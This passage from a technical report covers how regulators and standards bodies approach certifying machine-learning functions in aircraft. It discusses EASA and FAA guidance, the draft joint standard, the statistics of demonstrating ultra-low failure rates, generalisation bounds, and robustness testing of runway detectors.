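| 3B | The AI has full authority with no person involved | Landing a drone alone |

The AI level and the assurance level measure different things. A suggestion at AI Level 1B could be dangerous if the pilot has no time to check it, and an automatic action at Level 2A could be harmless. EASA adjusts its objectives to both levels. It also warns that a human "in the loop" is not sufficient protection, because people may trust an output too much or too little.

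The main guidance is EASA's concept paper on machine learning. Its second issue, from March 2024, covers AI Levels 1 and 2. EASA describes the contents as usable objectives but not yet definitive or detailed guidance. The agency can still apply them to a particular project through a Certification Review Item or a special condition. A Certification Review Item is a document that records how EASA will settle a question with one applicant, and a special condition is a requirement for a design that the existing rules do not adequately cover. EASA was already applying the concept papers to certification projects this way when it wrote its second AI roadmap in 2023.

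EASA's objectives specify what an applicant must address more strictly than how good the result must be. A "quantifiable" bound on generalisation could be too loose to be useful, so the applicant and the agency still have to agree on an acceptable value. EASA also requires enough explainability for people to understand the outputs to an appropriate extent, with different information for engineers and pilots. Where full insight into the model's logic is impossible, EASA expects the applicant to reduce the remaining risk with additional safety measures.

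EASA published a proposed third issue on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the new issue adds AI Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results instead of supplying labelled answers) and symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit knowledge. According to mefby's summary, the proposal includes two forms of supervision for Level 3, in which either a person intervenes remotely when alerted or an independent system takes over monitoring the AI.

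The same summary describes a proposal that EASA calls net safety benefit. Safety assessments traditionally cover what happens when a function fails and give no credit for accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, if an applicant shows that an AI function makes operations safer overall, EASA could lower the function's required assurance level by one step. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a set minimum. The idea is reasonable for a system that warns crews who would otherwise get no warning. But the predicted benefit has to be reliable, because the applicant would use it to justify doing less assurance work. EASA also proposes "shadow operations", in which a system runs in service to gather data. This data could help test such predictions.

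### The proposed European rules and the AI Act

The formal rules are further behind. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems at AI Levels 1 and 2. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA also wanted to encourage controlled experimentation in lower-risk areas.

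The notice responds to the EU AI Act, a general law on AI that applies to aviation indirectly. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take those requirements into account when it adopts detailed rules under the EU's civil aviation law. EASA's task is to translate them into rules that fit aviation's existing approval process.

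The EU amended both laws through Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation postponed the high-risk obligations, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The change for aviation was much smaller, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the text, reports that the legislators called it a technical correction. Manufacturers of aircraft systems still have to wait for EASA's rules to learn what the Act means for them.

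Public comments on EASA's notice closed in March 2026. As of 10 September, the agency had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. This is a large job because the terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* list 17 regulations or sets of rules to amend, from aircraft design to pilot licensing and ground handling. Until this work is done, applicants have to rely on the concept papers and the requirements EASA sets for each project.

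### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA held technical meetings with industry in 2022 and 2023 and drew on them for its 2024 roadmap. The roadmap's main principle is to keep existing methods unless they are clearly insufficient. The FAA wants to start with functions whose failure would do little harm and to gain experience in lower-risk settings such as experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It also intends to rely on industry standards.

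The agency warns against personifying AI, because designers and developers must remain accountable for what a system does. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret this to mean that applicants must show that a system's decisions trace to requirements and that people can understand or oversee those decisions. For a neural network, the applicant will usually have to trace requirements to the constituent as a whole.

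The FAA and an applicant use an issue paper to record a new certification problem and the agreed way to resolve it. Collins Aerospace began this process for its altitude-advice function with a white paper describing the network, its ODD, the training data and procedure, and the test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance that applies to several of the FAA's equipment standards. Although the network was only one part of a larger piece of software, it still required all the normal assurance work.

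This approach produces evidence that suits a real product, and the FAA does not have to guess what companies will build. However, other applicants may not know what the agency accepted or why. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, want regulators to publish more detailed issue papers for common uses.

In its meetings with industry, the FAA also described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to write requirements for each and show that the deployed system meets them. The last column gives invented examples of evidence for the runway detector.

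| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs in the modelling data | Corners lie 0.8 pixels from the marked positions on average |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside its ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) | Results for permitted approaches, and for a motorway or a snow-covered field |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model makes predictions | An average error of 1.1 pixels on new landings |
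| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the output is | 95% confidence that at least 99% of corners are within two pixels |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | A corner moves 0.3 pixels when brightness changes by 5% |
| Data completeness | How well the modelling data cover the valid input values | The share of ODD cells that contain enough images |

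Precision and expected error differ because a network that memorised its training images would have excellent precision but make large errors on new landings.

For a model f, an input x and a small disturbance δ, one way to measure sensitivity is:

sensitivity = size of [f(x + δ) − f(x)] / size of δ

Low sensitivity is good when the disturbance is a change in brightness. But the output should change when the runway moves across the image. A broken detector that always outputs the same corners would have a sensitivity of zero. The requirement therefore has to specify which changes the model should ignore.

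The FAA's definition of behaviour is also unusual. Engineers normally call behaviour unintended if no requirement specifies it, wherever it occurs. Under the FAA's definition, if a detector misplaces a runway inside its ODD because the approach lights are off, that is intended behaviour with a large error. An applicant that looked for unintended behaviour only outside the ODD could miss the detector's dependence on the lights.

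The roadmap does not set detailed certification rules. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the FAA and EASA as still developing their guidance. The FAA-sponsored June 2026 report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* is research, so following its recommendations does not by itself count as compliance.

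### The draft joint standard

The joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing the standard that would bring the two approaches together, designated ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. If both regulators recognise it, a manufacturer could use one body of evidence in Europe and the United States, as it already can with DO-178C.

The draft that the committee presented to the FAA in August 2025 covers equipment for crewed and uncrewed aircraft and for air traffic management. It follows the W-shaped process, with fewer objectives for less critical functions. It adds a layer for the machine-learning constituent between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. The first issue covers only frozen models trained by supervised learning, up to assurance Level C. It leaves out information security and human factors, so an applicant would need other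 guidance on assessing whether pilots can use the system safely.

The standard's publication date has slipped. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August. The committee was then aiming for June 2026. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) records that the standard was still an unpublished draft on 2 October 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026.

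The committee had planned a companion document of worked use cases for the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now lists it for June 2027. Early applicants may therefore get the standard months before its examples. The delay also matters to EASA, which says it will recognise the standard only if the content reflects a wide range of industry practice and experience from several use cases. EASA has also worried that the standard would arrive too late to support its rulemaking.

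### Process evidence and measurements of the finished model

The FAA has a different concern, that the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the model they deploy. In its presentation, the committee describes the standard as performance-based, with system-level requirements for how well the model must work, and defends a controlled process as a way to limit development errors and unintended behaviour.

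Some errors are much easier to find by reviewing the development process than by examining the finished model. Suppose half the people labelling the images put the runway corners at the edge of the asphalt and the other half at the painted edge line. If the test images contain the same inconsistency, the detector's measured error may look acceptable even though its corners are in the wrong place. Reviewing the labelling instructions would expose the problem. Process records can also show that frames from one landing ended up in both the training and test sets, which would make the measured error too low.

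But the FAA has the stronger argument on this point, because the same process can produce two networks with different faults. Developers usually start training from random weights, so two runs on the same data may produce one detector that works in low sun and another that does not. Their process records would be almost identical. Only measurements of each finished detector can show how often it fails and in which conditions.

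Measurements reveal little about conditions missing from the test data. A low expected error on 10,000 dry-weather landings gives no assurance about wet runways. Checking data completeness is meant to catch such omissions, but engineers can measure completeness only against the conditions they thought to list. If nobody listed runways closed for repair, with large crosses painted on them, the data could appear complete without a single example of one.

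A disciplined process can also miss a hazard, since it depends on people defining the operational design domain well. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) criticises both ED-324 and EASA's proposed rules for lacking a structural test of whether the document governing an AI system is complete. Such a test could catch an empty category, but it could not identify a hazard that nobody had imagined. Pilot reviews, in-service trials and monitors that detect unfamiliar images are more likely to find one.

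The two regulators are closer in practice than the dispute suggests. EASA's objectives call for measured performance and bounds on generalisation, and Collins had to describe its training process to the FAA. A sensible approval would use both kinds of evidence, using measurements to judge whether the model is good enough and process records to judge whether the measurements are believable. The agencies still disagree, mainly about which evidence should carry more weight when one kind is weak. Until they settle this, a company that wants to sell in both markets may have to prepare two sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that this cost could keep some machine-learning products off aircraft.

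## Generalisation: what testing can show about flights not yet flown

Test results describe images that developers already have, but a runway detector has to work in landings that have not happened yet. Generalisation is how well a model performs on new data from its operating domain. Engineers measure it with the generalisation error:

generalisation error = average loss over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs in operation

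The loss can be a distance in pixels, or 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, in which case the average is an error rate. Developers cannot calculate this average exactly, because it includes future inputs, so they estimate it from test images. The generalisation gap is the difference between the generalisation error and the error on the training images. A detector that fails on 0.02% of its training images and 0.1% of new ones has a gap of 0.08 percentage points. A small gap does not make a detector useful, since one that fails on 30% of both has no gap.

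Robustness, a separate property, concerns whether the output stays acceptable when something disturbs the input. A detector could be right in 99.9% of landings and still go wrong when dirt gets on the lens. Another could put the corners in the same wrong place with or without the dirt.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of p per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−pT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a test must be long enough that a system with rate p would pass it only 5% of the time:

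e^(−pT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

This applies only if the test ends without a single failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one failure. That implies 100 million flight hours in total, or 3.3 million a year. The world's airlines have roughly 30,000 aircraft, which at the same rate of use would fly about 100 million hours a year.

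| Rate to show | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft | Time for 30,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | about a month | about a day |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 9 years | under four months |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 900 years | 30 years |

A determined company could therefore show by testing that a system meets the 10⁻⁵ target for major failure conditions, but not the 10⁻⁹ target for catastrophic ones, because the fleet would have to fly with the unproven system for decades.

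Butler and Finelli made the same argument at NASA, also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated how long a test would run, on average, before the first failure of a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour flight. It would take 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

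They then examined two possible ways around this problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an experiment they analysed, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain why finding and fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it removes less risk. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. They add that a fix can introduce a new fault, which only a long failure-free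 run afterwards can rule out. New faults are a serious problem for neural networks, because retraining to correct one mistake can change nearly every weight.

The other option is to combine several versions of a program and let them vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them will fail together about three times in 10¹² runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, described by Butler and Finelli, 27 versions written for the same task failed together far more often than independence would predict. Networks trained on the same images could easily fail on the same inputs too. Showing that they don't would take as much testing as showing that a single system is ultra-reliable.

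*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a safety standard used in many industries, recommends statistical testing with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### How many images a test needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of test images needed to estimate an error rate. If n images are independent and come from the same distribution as the images in service, the measured and true error rates will differ by at most ε with probability 1 − δ, provided that

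n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Estimating the error rate to within 0.001 at 95% confidence takes n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.001²), or about 1.8 million images. Making that margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many. According to the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of an EASA-managed project, a margin of 0.0001 at 99% confidence would need 265 million. With 1,800 images, about as many real landing pictures as the LARD collection contains, the error rate would be known only to within 3.2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

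Hoeffding's inequality requires a large sample because it holds for any error rate and bounds the estimate from both sides. A developer who only wants to show that the error rate is below 0.1% could do so with 3,000 independent images and no mistakes, by the same 3/p rule as before. But a good detector with a true error rate of 0.05% would have only a 22% chance of passing this test, so a sensible test uses more images and allows a few errors.

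The calculation also assumes that the developer froze the network before using the test set. If a team tries 100 finished networks on the same images and keeps the best, some of that network's apparent quality will be luck. Guaranteeing the same accuracy for all 100 at once requires 4.1 million images instead of 1.8 million.

Video makes it tempting to count frames, since a camera that takes ten pictures a second collects 36,000 an hour. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if the detector gets one wrong, it will probably get the next one wrong too. A standard formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent images that m frames of one landing are worth:

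effective number = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between errors in two frames of the same landing. If the detector runs for the last minute, m is 600. With r = 0.5, those 600 frames provide about as much information as two independent images. Reaching 1.8 million independent images would take more than 900,000 landings.

### From errors per frame to failures per hour

Aviation sets its targets per flight hour, while developers of detectors measure errors per image. Butler and Finelli give the conversion for a program that processes K inputs per hour, each with a constant and independent chance p of a dangerous error:

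failures per hour ≈ K × p

At 36,000 frames an hour, a limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour allows a dangerous error in only one frame in 3.6 billion. The example detector, with errors in 0.1% of frames, would make 36 errors an hour, so it could be acceptable only if the rest of the system tolerates isolated errors.

Whether the errors are isolated matters more than their average rate. Suppose the system gives a wrong warning only after three wrong frames in a row. If 0.1% of frames are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that any three consecutive frames are all wrong is 0.001³, or 10⁻⁹. Over the 600 frames of a landing, the chance of a wrong warning is about 6 × 10⁻⁷. Now suppose the detector gets every frame wrong in one landing out of a thousand, perhaps because the runway is wet, and every frame right in the others. The error rate per frame is still 0.1%, but the chance of a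 wrong warning is 10⁻³ per landing, more than a thousand times higher.

An applicant should therefore count the landings that contain a dangerous sequence of errors. This makes the test more meaningful but requires many more landings, because each landing then counts only once.

### Bounds from the complexity of the network

Test images are expensive, so theorists have looked for bounds that use the training images as well. The difficulty is that training has already fitted the network to those images, which makes its error on them too low. The bounds correct for this by adding a penalty:

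generalisation error ≤ training error + penalty

The penalty grows with a measure of the network's complexity and shrinks with the number of training images. Older measures are based on everything a network of the same design could learn. A network with millions of weights can memorise arbitrary answers, so the worst case is very poor even if the trained network is good.

PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") use a narrower measure. The developer chooses a probability distribution over the weights before training, and the bound depends on how far training moves it. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL. In McAllester's version, for N training images and confidence 1 − δ,

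penalty = √[(KL + ln(1/δ) + 2.5 ln N + 8) / (2N − 1)]

Suppose a network with 567,434 weights is trained on 60,000 images, and each weight adds one unit to KL. The penalty is then about √(567,000 / 120,000), or 2.2. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, this bound is vacuous, meaning it is true but rules out no error rate.

The MLEAP Consortium tried a range of generalisation bounds on Fashion-MNIST, a public set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. It used six networks with about 567,000 to 22 million weights. Giving all ten classes equal probability would produce a loss of 2.3. The measured gap between training and test loss was at most 0.4. The bounds calculated before training ranged from 1.8 to more than 62,000. Using the trained networks' weights lowered many of the bounds, but the lowest was still 1.2.

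The researchers then redesigned a network to have only about 425,000 weights. One PAC-Bayes bound fell from 14.4 to 0.8, while accuracy on the test images dropped from 91% to 89%. Even this bound guaranteed only a loss below about 1, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of 37%. The test loss was 0.29.

Some of the bounds came from research published as late as 2022. One of them measures how well a network trained on part of the data reproduces the decision boundaries of the original. It gave 10 for all six networks and 3.6 for the smaller design, and even 3.6 is far too loose. On the project's aviation examples, the consortium obtained tight bounds for relatively small networks but only vacuous ones for deep networks.

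Loose bounds might still help developers choose between designs, but the evidence for this is mixed. For one family of networks, the bounds favoured the smallest design, while the consortium's experiments with training settings favoured a larger one. The project also exposed a weakness in EASA's objective LM-14, under which applicants check that the test error stays within the bound. The consortium found that its networks could meet it even though the bounds were too loose to give any confidence in the networks' performance. For a large frozen network, a carefully collected test set is better evidence than any of these complexity bounds.

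### Whether the data match the flights

Even a huge test set gives a misleading estimate of performance if its landings are unlike those the system will face in service. Test data therefore need to be complete, meaning they include every relevant condition in the operational design domain, and representative, meaning those conditions occur in the same proportions as in service.

A data set that is representative of real landings can contain too few examples of rare conditions. If low sun occurs in 0.2% of landings, a representative set of 50,000 images has only about 100 with low sun, too few for training or for a precise test. Developers therefore collect extra examples of rare conditions, which makes the set less representative. They can correct for this by measuring the error in each condition separately and weighting it by the condition's share of real landings.

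Suppose a detector fails on 0.02% of ordinary images and 5% of images with low sun. With low sun in 0.2% of landings, the overall error rate is 0.998 × 0.02% + 0.002 × 5%, or about 0.03%. An airline with many evening arrivals on west-facing runways might meet low sun in 4% of landings. Its error rate would be 0.22%, about seven times as high, with the same network. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the reliability of ordinary software also depends on where people use it. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

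The MLEAP Consortium looked for tools to measure completeness and representativeness. It identified more than fifteen factors that affect them and drew on more than 80 publications, but found almost no tools made for the purpose. None of the methods it tried could isolate even some of the factors, and all of them needed expert interpretation. Several gave useful information about tabular and image data, but the attempts on speech data did not help. Part of the difficulty is fundamental, because an objective measurement requires knowing the full range and frequency of real-world conditions, and developers who knew that would have little need for the measurement.

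The consortium also examined three aviation applications:

| Application | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing air traffic control speech | At most 10% of words wrong, whatever the accent, noise or speed | Further training brought public models close to an existing Airbus model, but they needed more improvement to meet the target |
| Finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft | Detect 95% of damage | The first model was too large for the available data and could not grade severity; a newer one reached about 95% accuracy |
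| Replacing the ACAS Xu tables | Reproduce the tables completely | Models learned suitable manoeuvres, but correcting for rare advisories brought no clear gain in generalisation |

These results come from development projects, so better ones may be possible, but they show how much a headline figure leaves out. A damage detector with 95% accuracy might miss only tiny scratches, or it might miss every dent near a door. The consortium wants applicants to explain the remaining errors and let experts decide whether they are acceptable.

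### Simulation and the search for rare failures

Simulation can supply more flight hours than real aircraft can. If 10,000 computers each simulate flight at 100 times real speed, they will cover 3 billion hours in about four months. Butler and Finelli doubted that faster testing would help, partly because checking each answer takes time. That objection doesn't apply to a runway detector tested in simulation, because the runway's position is already known.

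Simulation assumes that the simulated flights resemble real ones closely enough, including in rare cases. Suppose real aircraft meet some condition once in 10 million hours, the detector always fails in it, and the simulator leaves it out. The true failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁷ per hour, however many billions of simulated hours pass without a failure. This matters less for ACAS Xu, whose input is a handful of numbers about two aircraft, although the MLEAP Consortium points out that real sensors add errors to those numbers. For a camera, the simulator has to reproduce wet concrete, glare and dirty lenses well enough that the network processes them as it would the real ones.

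Importance sampling reduces the number of simulated flights. Engineers deliberately simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correct for it. If f(x) is the real probability of a situation x and g(x) is its probability in the simulation, then

failure probability ≈ average of [1 if the system fails, otherwise 0] × f(x)/g(x)

Suppose thick haze occurs in one landing out of 10,000 and low sun in one out of 1,000. If they are independent, they coincide once in 10 million landings. Engineers simulate only that combination, and the detector fails in 100 of 1,000 runs. The combination therefore adds an estimated 0.1 × 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁸, failures per landing, and the estimate takes a thousand runs instead of billions. But if haze and low sun tend to occur together and coincide once in 100,000 landings, the estimate is a hundred times too low. The method also misses failures in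 situations that the engineers did not choose to sample.

Adaptive stress testing helps choose which situations to test. A search program, often trained by reinforcement learning, picks disturbances step by step, such as a gust followed by a sensor error, and is rewarded for causing a failure through a likely sequence of events. This is a good way to find weaknesses before customers encounter them, but it does not measure how often the system fails, and it may find no failures only because the search was poor.

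### Credit for experience in service

A company could also install a detector that records its answers while the pilot flies, much as in the shadow operations EASA envisages, and check those answers against satellite positioning. At the rate of use in Littlewood and Strigini's example, 100 aircraft would collect more than 300,000 hours in a year, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour if no failure occurred.

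Extrapolating further from the same evidence is risky. An engineer who starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and then sees T hours without a failure, would put the probability that the next s hours are also failure-free at T / (T + s). A year without a failure therefore gives only an even chance of another. An engineer with good reasons to expect high reliability could be more confident, but those reasons would have to come from outside the flight record. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different kinds of evidence can justify a stronger reliability claim, but not one of 10⁻⁹.

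Relying on service experience also means assuming that the network and its surroundings stay the same. Hours flown at large, well-lit airports are weak evidence of how the network will perform at small, dark ones, and a retrained network needs a new argument for why the old hours should count.

### Statistical certificates

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate based on sampling. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances a system must tolerate. The developer then uses the RoMA method, which makes many randomly disturbed copies of an input and records, for each copy, the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be transformed to do so, RoMA calculates the probability that a score will cross a danger threshold. A second method, gRoMA, averages the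 results over many inputs and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error.

RoMA needs no access to the network's weights and works on networks too large for exact methods. On small ACAS Xu networks, its estimates came within 1% of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

However, an error of 1% is very large next to a target of 10⁻⁹. A normal distribution fitted to a few samples can give probabilities this small, since a threshold six standard deviations above the average corresponds to about 10⁻⁹. But a thousand samples will rarely include anything much more than three standard deviations out, so they cannot show that the distribution still fits at six. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

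Levy and Perl suggest using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a target of 10⁻⁹ would need at 99% confidence. They do not give the number, which is about 2 × 10¹⁸. At a million images per second, the test would take more than 70,000 years. Their worked example, an automatic braking system for cars, contains no measured results. It also compares a probability per image with a limit per hour without converting between them.

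The certificate is also limited as evidence of generalisation because the method disturbs only images that the network already classifies correctly. A network that missed 5% of pedestrians in clear, undisturbed images could still get a perfect score, because the method discards the misclassified images at the start.

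## Robustness: how far an input may change before the output fails

A detector that performs well on new landings can still go wrong when something disturbs the picture slightly. The usual definition of robustness deals with one input at a time. Let f be the network, x an input such as a camera image, and ε the largest disturbance to allow for. The network is locally robust at x if, for every input x′,

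‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies f(x′) = f(x)

The double bars stand for the size of a difference, so the condition means that no input within distance ε of x changes the output. This suits a network that chooses between a few answers. Corner positions always move a little, so for a runway detector the condition becomes

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

where δ is the largest acceptable movement, say two pixels.

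Engineers also have to choose how to measure the distance between two images. They can take the largest change in any pixel, count the changed pixels, or use the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If one pixel switches from black to white, the distance is the maximum possible by the first measure but only one by the second.

The MLEAP Consortium points out that a robustness proof for one image does not apply to another. A global proof would require the condition to hold at every input in the operational design domain (ODD). Engineers can specify those inputs for ACAS Xu, which has only a few, all with known ranges, but nobody can list which pixel patterns are valid views of a runway.

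The condition also compares the network's output only with its own output on the original input, so a robust output can still be wrong. The consortium examined an aircraft damage detector that had correctly classified only 61 of 105 marked areas in undisturbed images. Changing the pixels in and around its detections by about one brightness level out of 255 did not alter any of the detections, including the wrong ones.

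### What a small-distance guarantee covers

Suppose engineers prove that the estimated positions of the runway corners move by at most two pixels when no pixel in a particular image changes by more than two brightness levels. The proof covers far more images than anyone could test. Even in a patch of 50 by 50 pixels, letting each pixel rise by one level, fall by one or stay the same gives 3²⁵⁰⁰ images, or about 10¹¹⁹³. For that image, the proof rules out a larger error caused by camera noise within the two-level limit.

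The guarantee does not cover a rainstorm, which changes nearly every pixel by far more than two levels. The runway has not moved, so the network should place its corners in the same positions, but it could place them anywhere without violating the guarantee. The guarantee also does not cover a few dead pixels in the camera, which affect a tiny part of the image but may each change by 200 levels.

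Even the next frame can fall outside the range of changes that a proof covers. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second moves seven metres between frames a tenth of a second apart. At 1.2 kilometres, a runway 45 metres wide spans about 34 pixels in the example camera, and moving seven metres closer shifts each edge by about a tenth of a pixel. If the edge paint is 120 levels brighter than the asphalt, pixels along the edge change by about 12 levels. Proofs around 50,000 test images would therefore cover hardly any of the images the camera takes in service, but they are still useful evidence that the network's output has no sudden jumps near typical images.

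### Natural disturbances, distribution shift and attacks

An engineer can usually test the effect of natural disturbances, such as fog, glare, a dirty lens or sensor noise, by adding them to a clear image and checking whether the output is still acceptable. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies this method to 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways from the LARD collection. Brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise were each added at three severities, which gave 33,180 disturbed images for testing runtime monitors. The aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so checking those values could not reveal the fog.

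Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use. Often the new image has no original to compare it with. For example, an image of a desert runway is not a disturbed version of an image of a runway in France. Choosing an ε does not help in these cases, so engineers have to test the network on data from another source.

An attacker can also disturb an input on purpose. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. The alteration can be no larger than ordinary noise because its pattern matters more than its size. Suppose a network's output depended on a plain weighted sum of 307,200 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and every weight equal to 0.001 or −0.001. Random noise of one brightness level, or 1/255, mostly cancels out:

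typical change from noise = √307,200 × 0.001 / 255 ≈ 0.002

If every pixel instead changes in whichever direction raises the sum, nothing cancels:

largest possible change = 307,200 × 0.001 / 255 ≈ 1.2

The second result is more than 500 times the first. A ReLU network behaves like a weighted sum over very small distances. A detector can therefore pass thousands of tests with random noise and still fail on a nearby input.

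EASA distinguishes "stability" under ordinary fluctuations, such as sensor noise, from "robustness" under adverse conditions, such as snow and fog, including inputs from outside the ODD. Applicants must verify both for the trained model (LM-12 and LM-13) and again for the version that runs on the aircraft (IMP-09 and IMP-10). The standards bodies ISO and IEC tend to use "robustness" for both, according to *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues' summary of the consortium's project.

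Under objective LM-02, as worded in EASA (2024), the applicant proposes the measures of robustness and the acceptable levels, as with generalisation. The EU AI Act is no more specific. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) find in *Lost in Vagueness* that it underspecifies both the definition of robustness and the method of assessing it.

### Whether training gives similar results each time

Another EASA objective, LM-11, concerns the stability of the training algorithm. Let P(D) be the performance, on a fixed test set, of a network trained on data set D. Training is stable if

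|P(D) − P(D′)| < ε

for any two data sets D and D′ that share enough of their examples. This is a different ε, a limit on the change in performance.

An unstable training algorithm poses no direct danger in flight if the detector is frozen, but it could make the next retrained version worse. Instability also suggests that the good result of the first training run was partly luck.

The MLEAP Consortium repeatedly retrained a small network that looks for craters in images from the Rosetta space mission, each time removing more of the roughly 1,000 training images. Accuracy started at about 97% and then varied by up to 20 percentage points. It fell sharply when about 10% of the images had been removed and recovered at 12%.

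Accuracy dropped when the removed images mostly showed craters from directly above, and recovered when the removed images showed them at a slant. This suggests that the network had formed two groups within the class "crater" and that its accuracy depended on the balance between them. Nobody had specified this division, and it was not visible in the overall accuracy of 97%. Removing even one image of each class sometimes caused a large drop. Some of the variation could come from the random initial weights, which could be checked by repeating the training on identical data.

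For large networks, the objective may be impossible to meet this way. The consortium estimated that training a large speech recogniser once would take 2,000 days on its server's ordinary processors, because the model did not fit in the graphics processor's memory. A smaller version trained in ten hours but got nearly every word wrong. The consortium concluded that an auditor might need access to the applicant's computers to check the result.

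### Tests on runway detectors

Physical disturbances are easier to search than pixel noise because a few numbers describe them. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, used this to test a complete landing system built from a YOLOv8 detector and a geometric solver. The detector finds the four runway corners, and the solver calculates the aircraft's position from them and the runway's known coordinates. They called the system robust on an image if

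largest value of ‖estimated position − true position‖ ≤ 1,000 metres

over all the camera rolls and contrast changes in a stated range. This definition compares the answer with the truth, so a stable wrong answer does not pass.

They took 100 images from the second version of LARD and tried to find the worst disturbance for each in three ways:

- a gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts the disturbance in the direction that increases the error
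- random sampling
- GeoRobust, a global search that divides the range into boxes and keeps subdividing those that could still contain the worst case

With roll up to 10 degrees either way and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original, GeoRobust raised the median error above 1,000 metres within two seconds per image, so at least half the images failed. The gradient search levelled off at a median error of about 500 metres because it got stuck at disturbances that were only locally the worst. It did no better than random sampling when only roll varied, and did worse when contrast also varied. With roll up to 30 degrees and more extreme contrast, GeoRobust made nearly every image fail.

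The system was also more fragile close to the runway. Within 2,600 metres, a roll range of about 15 degrees was enough to make 90% of images fail, compared with about 30 degrees further out. The training data may explain this. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) limited roll to 10 degrees within 2,500 metres of the runway but allowed 30 degrees beyond 4,500 metres. The detector seems to have failed at about the largest roll angles in its training examples. Some of the disturbed images were also outside the ODD, because Theau and Ducoffe added their roll to any roll already in the image.

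These results do not show how a certifiable product would perform. The 1,000-metre limit is very large for an aircraft at most six kilometres from the runway. On 1,000 images without added disturbances, the median error was already about 200 metres, and it was still 70 metres when the solver received the true corners. Rotating an image also leaves gaps, which the researchers filled with mirrored scenery that no real camera would record.

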